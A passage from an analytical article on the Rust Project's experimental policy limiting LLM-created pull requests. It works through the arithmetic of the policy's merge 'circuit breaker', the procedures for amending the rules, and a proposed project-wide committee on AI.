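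A survey could fill some of the gaps by asking reviewers how long labelled PRs take them and, if it is anonymous, asking authors whether they always disclose AI use. As described, though, the survey is mainly about opinions. It would also miss people who stopped contributing some time ago, or never started, because they found the rules too strict or too loose.

### The circuit breaker

The policy also limits how much LLM-created code the project can merge during the experiment. If LLM-created PRs make up more than half of those merged in a six-week window, the project must stop merging new ones for at least ten days and until their share falls below half. This is meant to prevent LLMs from "overwhelming" the codebase or becoming necessary in practice. The six-week window matches the release cycle, and the ten-day minimum matches the wait at the end of a final comment period (FCP).

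At 12 merges a day, a six-week window holds 504 PRs, and the 253rd LLM-created one trips the breaker. The real threshold is probably higher. In the queue snapshot, the estimated time for bors to clear 54 PRs was four days and two hours, or about 13 a day, but one entry was a batch of 23 PRs, and batches let bors merge faster than that. This Week in Rust (2026), a community newsletter, counted 724 merges across all rust-lang repositories in the week to 24 November. If all of them had been in rust-lang/rust, the breaker would trip at 2,173 LLM-created PRs at that rate, which is an upper limit. The newsletter had counted 550 merges in a week of July, before the policy, but two weekly totals for all the repositories don't show whether LLMs caused the difference.

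It would take about six LLM-created merges a day to reach even 253 in six weeks. Nelson mentioned only "dozens" of LLM PRs before the policy, and each one now needs a willing reviewer. The breaker is unlikely to trip soon unless established members, who can find reviewers more easily, start using LLMs to create much of the work they submit.

The breaker could also trip without any increase in LLM-created code. Suppose the project merges four LLM-created PRs and eight others a day, so a third are LLM-created. If volunteers become busy and the other PRs drop to three a day, the breaker trips after 34 days.

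How long a pause lasts depends on how far past half the share has gone. Take a project that merges six LLM-created and four human-written PRs a day. Its window holds 252 of the former and 168 of the latter. Once LLM merges stop, six of them drop out of the window every day, while new human merges replace the old ones. After 14 days, 168 LLM-created PRs remain and the two groups are equal. In general, if the LLM share was *s* and human merges continue at a steady rate, it takes 84(*s* − 0.5)/*s* days to return to half, however many PRs the project merges:

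| LLM share when merging stops | Days until the share is back to half | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.6 | 10 days |
| 52% | 3.2 | 10 days |
| 55% | 7.6 | 10 days |
| 60% | 14 | 14 days |
| 70% | 24 | 24 days |

The pause lasts longer than the ten-day minimum only if the share is above about 57%. The share could get that high if nobody was counting, but a program that checked every merge would trigger the pause at the 253rd PR, and the pause would last ten days. The policy strongly suggests automating the breaker so that inconsistent enforcement does not cause resentment. Automation would also keep pauses short and predictable.

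Such a program would have to count the PRs inside each batch, because counting a batch of 23 as one merge would badly distort the share. It would still count a handwritten typo fix the same as an LLM's thousand-line rewrite, because the limit applies to PRs, not the amount of code.

A more serious weakness is that a program can count only the PRs that people have labelled. If LLMs created 60% of merged PRs but a fifth of those had no label, the measured share would be 48% and would not trigger a pause. A pause also gives authors another reason to hide their LLM use, because only those who disclose it have to wait.

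The pause mostly delays LLM-created code rather than reducing it, unless authors give up or rewrite their code by hand. At six LLM-created and six human merges a day, ten days without LLM-created merges lowers their share to 43%. But people can still write and review LLM-created PRs during the pause, so 60 more could be ready when it ends. If the project merged them all at once, the share would return to half.

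Under the policy, the project is meant to use the pause to discuss, among other things, whether it is adopting AI sustainably and whether it still includes people who choose not to use LLMs. These questions address the possible harm more directly than the three that guide the experiment, so it would be a pity to ask them only once LLMs account for half of all merges.

### How the rules can change

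The policy sets out several procedures:

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Minor edit, such as fixing a typo | Ordinary approval of a PR |
| Adding or cancelling a rule | An MCP in each ratifying team, with two approvals and no concerns |
| Changing the advice in the dev guide | Nothing special |
| Dissolving the policy | An FCP by the ratifying teams, or a leadership council FCP that finds evidence of active harm to the project |
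| Overriding the policy | A policy from the proposed LLM committee or a similar project-wide body |
| Changing these procedures, if they prove unworkable | A leadership council FCP |

Nelson says that changing the policy should be easier than adopting it was, and it does take fewer approvals. The original text needed 24 sign-offs from the four teams clarfonthey counted, while a major amendment needs ten in total from all five teams. But a single unresolved concern in any team still blocks the amendment.

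Removing the disputed rule that contributors must disclose trivial changes would be a major change, so the bootstrap team, for instance, could block it even if the other four teams agreed. If all five teams approved, the removal would automatically apply to Clippy too, although Clippy's maintainers have no vote.

This procedure favours the existing rules. Members need all five teams to agree before they can relax the conditions if the experiment goes well, or end it if it goes badly. If the teams can't agree on a change, the experiment will continue, despite the stated intention that it should not be perpetual. The teams could reduce this risk by setting a date to publish the results and vote on what to do next.

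The leadership council route is restrictive because it requires an "objective concern" with evidence of active harm. A reviewer who has kept a record of wasted hours might be able to provide that evidence. The loss of contributors who left quietly is much harder to document, and the `ai-assisted` label provides no information about people who avoid LLMs.

The dev guide can change much faster, which makes sense for advice on writing tests or finding a reviewer. But some of its text reads like rules. For example, the Rust Project's guide for reviewers requires them to close certain soundness-critical PRs from members, even though the policy would allow those PRs. A maintainer could therefore tighten or loosen the rules in practice without asking the five teams, at least until someone noticed the conflict with the policy.

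A proposed comprehensibility team might help with this. It would help draft the project's process documents and keep them consistent, while other teams would still decide what the documents say. According to the Rust Blog, davidtwco's proposal for the team had passed its final comment period by mid-July.

### Has the policy changed since August?

By 30 August, the Rust Project's agent instructions linked to a "disclosure requirements" section of the policy. The 5 August text had no such section, so either someone had since added it or the link was broken.

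The August text expects authors to be honest about the extent of their LLM use. The agent instructions also require a disclosure to state the purpose, which the dev guide asks for only as a guideline. If the new section made stating the purpose compulsory, it added a rule and needed an MCP in all five teams. A section that only collected existing duties would have needed just an ordinary approval. Authors can avoid the question by stating both the extent and the purpose.

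### The proposed committee

The committee that would be able to override the policy was apparently still a proposal at the end of August. oli-obk, who suggested it, wanted its four or five members to represent different views, so that everyone in the project would feel able to approach at least one of them. In July the Rust Blog described the idea as under active discussion, and on 5 August Nelson wrote that the council was considering it. The project's update of 31 August does not mention it.

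A group of this size could respond to new models much faster than five teams can, and oli-obk wanted it to keep up with the industry without constantly changing the rules. But choosing its members would be difficult, because people who disagree about AI would know that the choice could decide the policy. Under the proposal, members should be able to make progress despite disagreement, which may rule out some people who feel most strongly. The five teams have in effect already consented, since under the text they ratified, whatever the committee adopts takes precedence.

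It is less clear how much of the five teams' policy the committee's rules would replace. The policy lists the committee among the ways it can be dissolved, but says only that the committee's rules "take precedence". If the committee began with rules for chat and forums, the experiment would probably continue in rust-lang/rust, because nothing would conflict with it. The committee could also protect code outside the five teams' control, for instance by applying the "non-critical" condition to `stdarch`.
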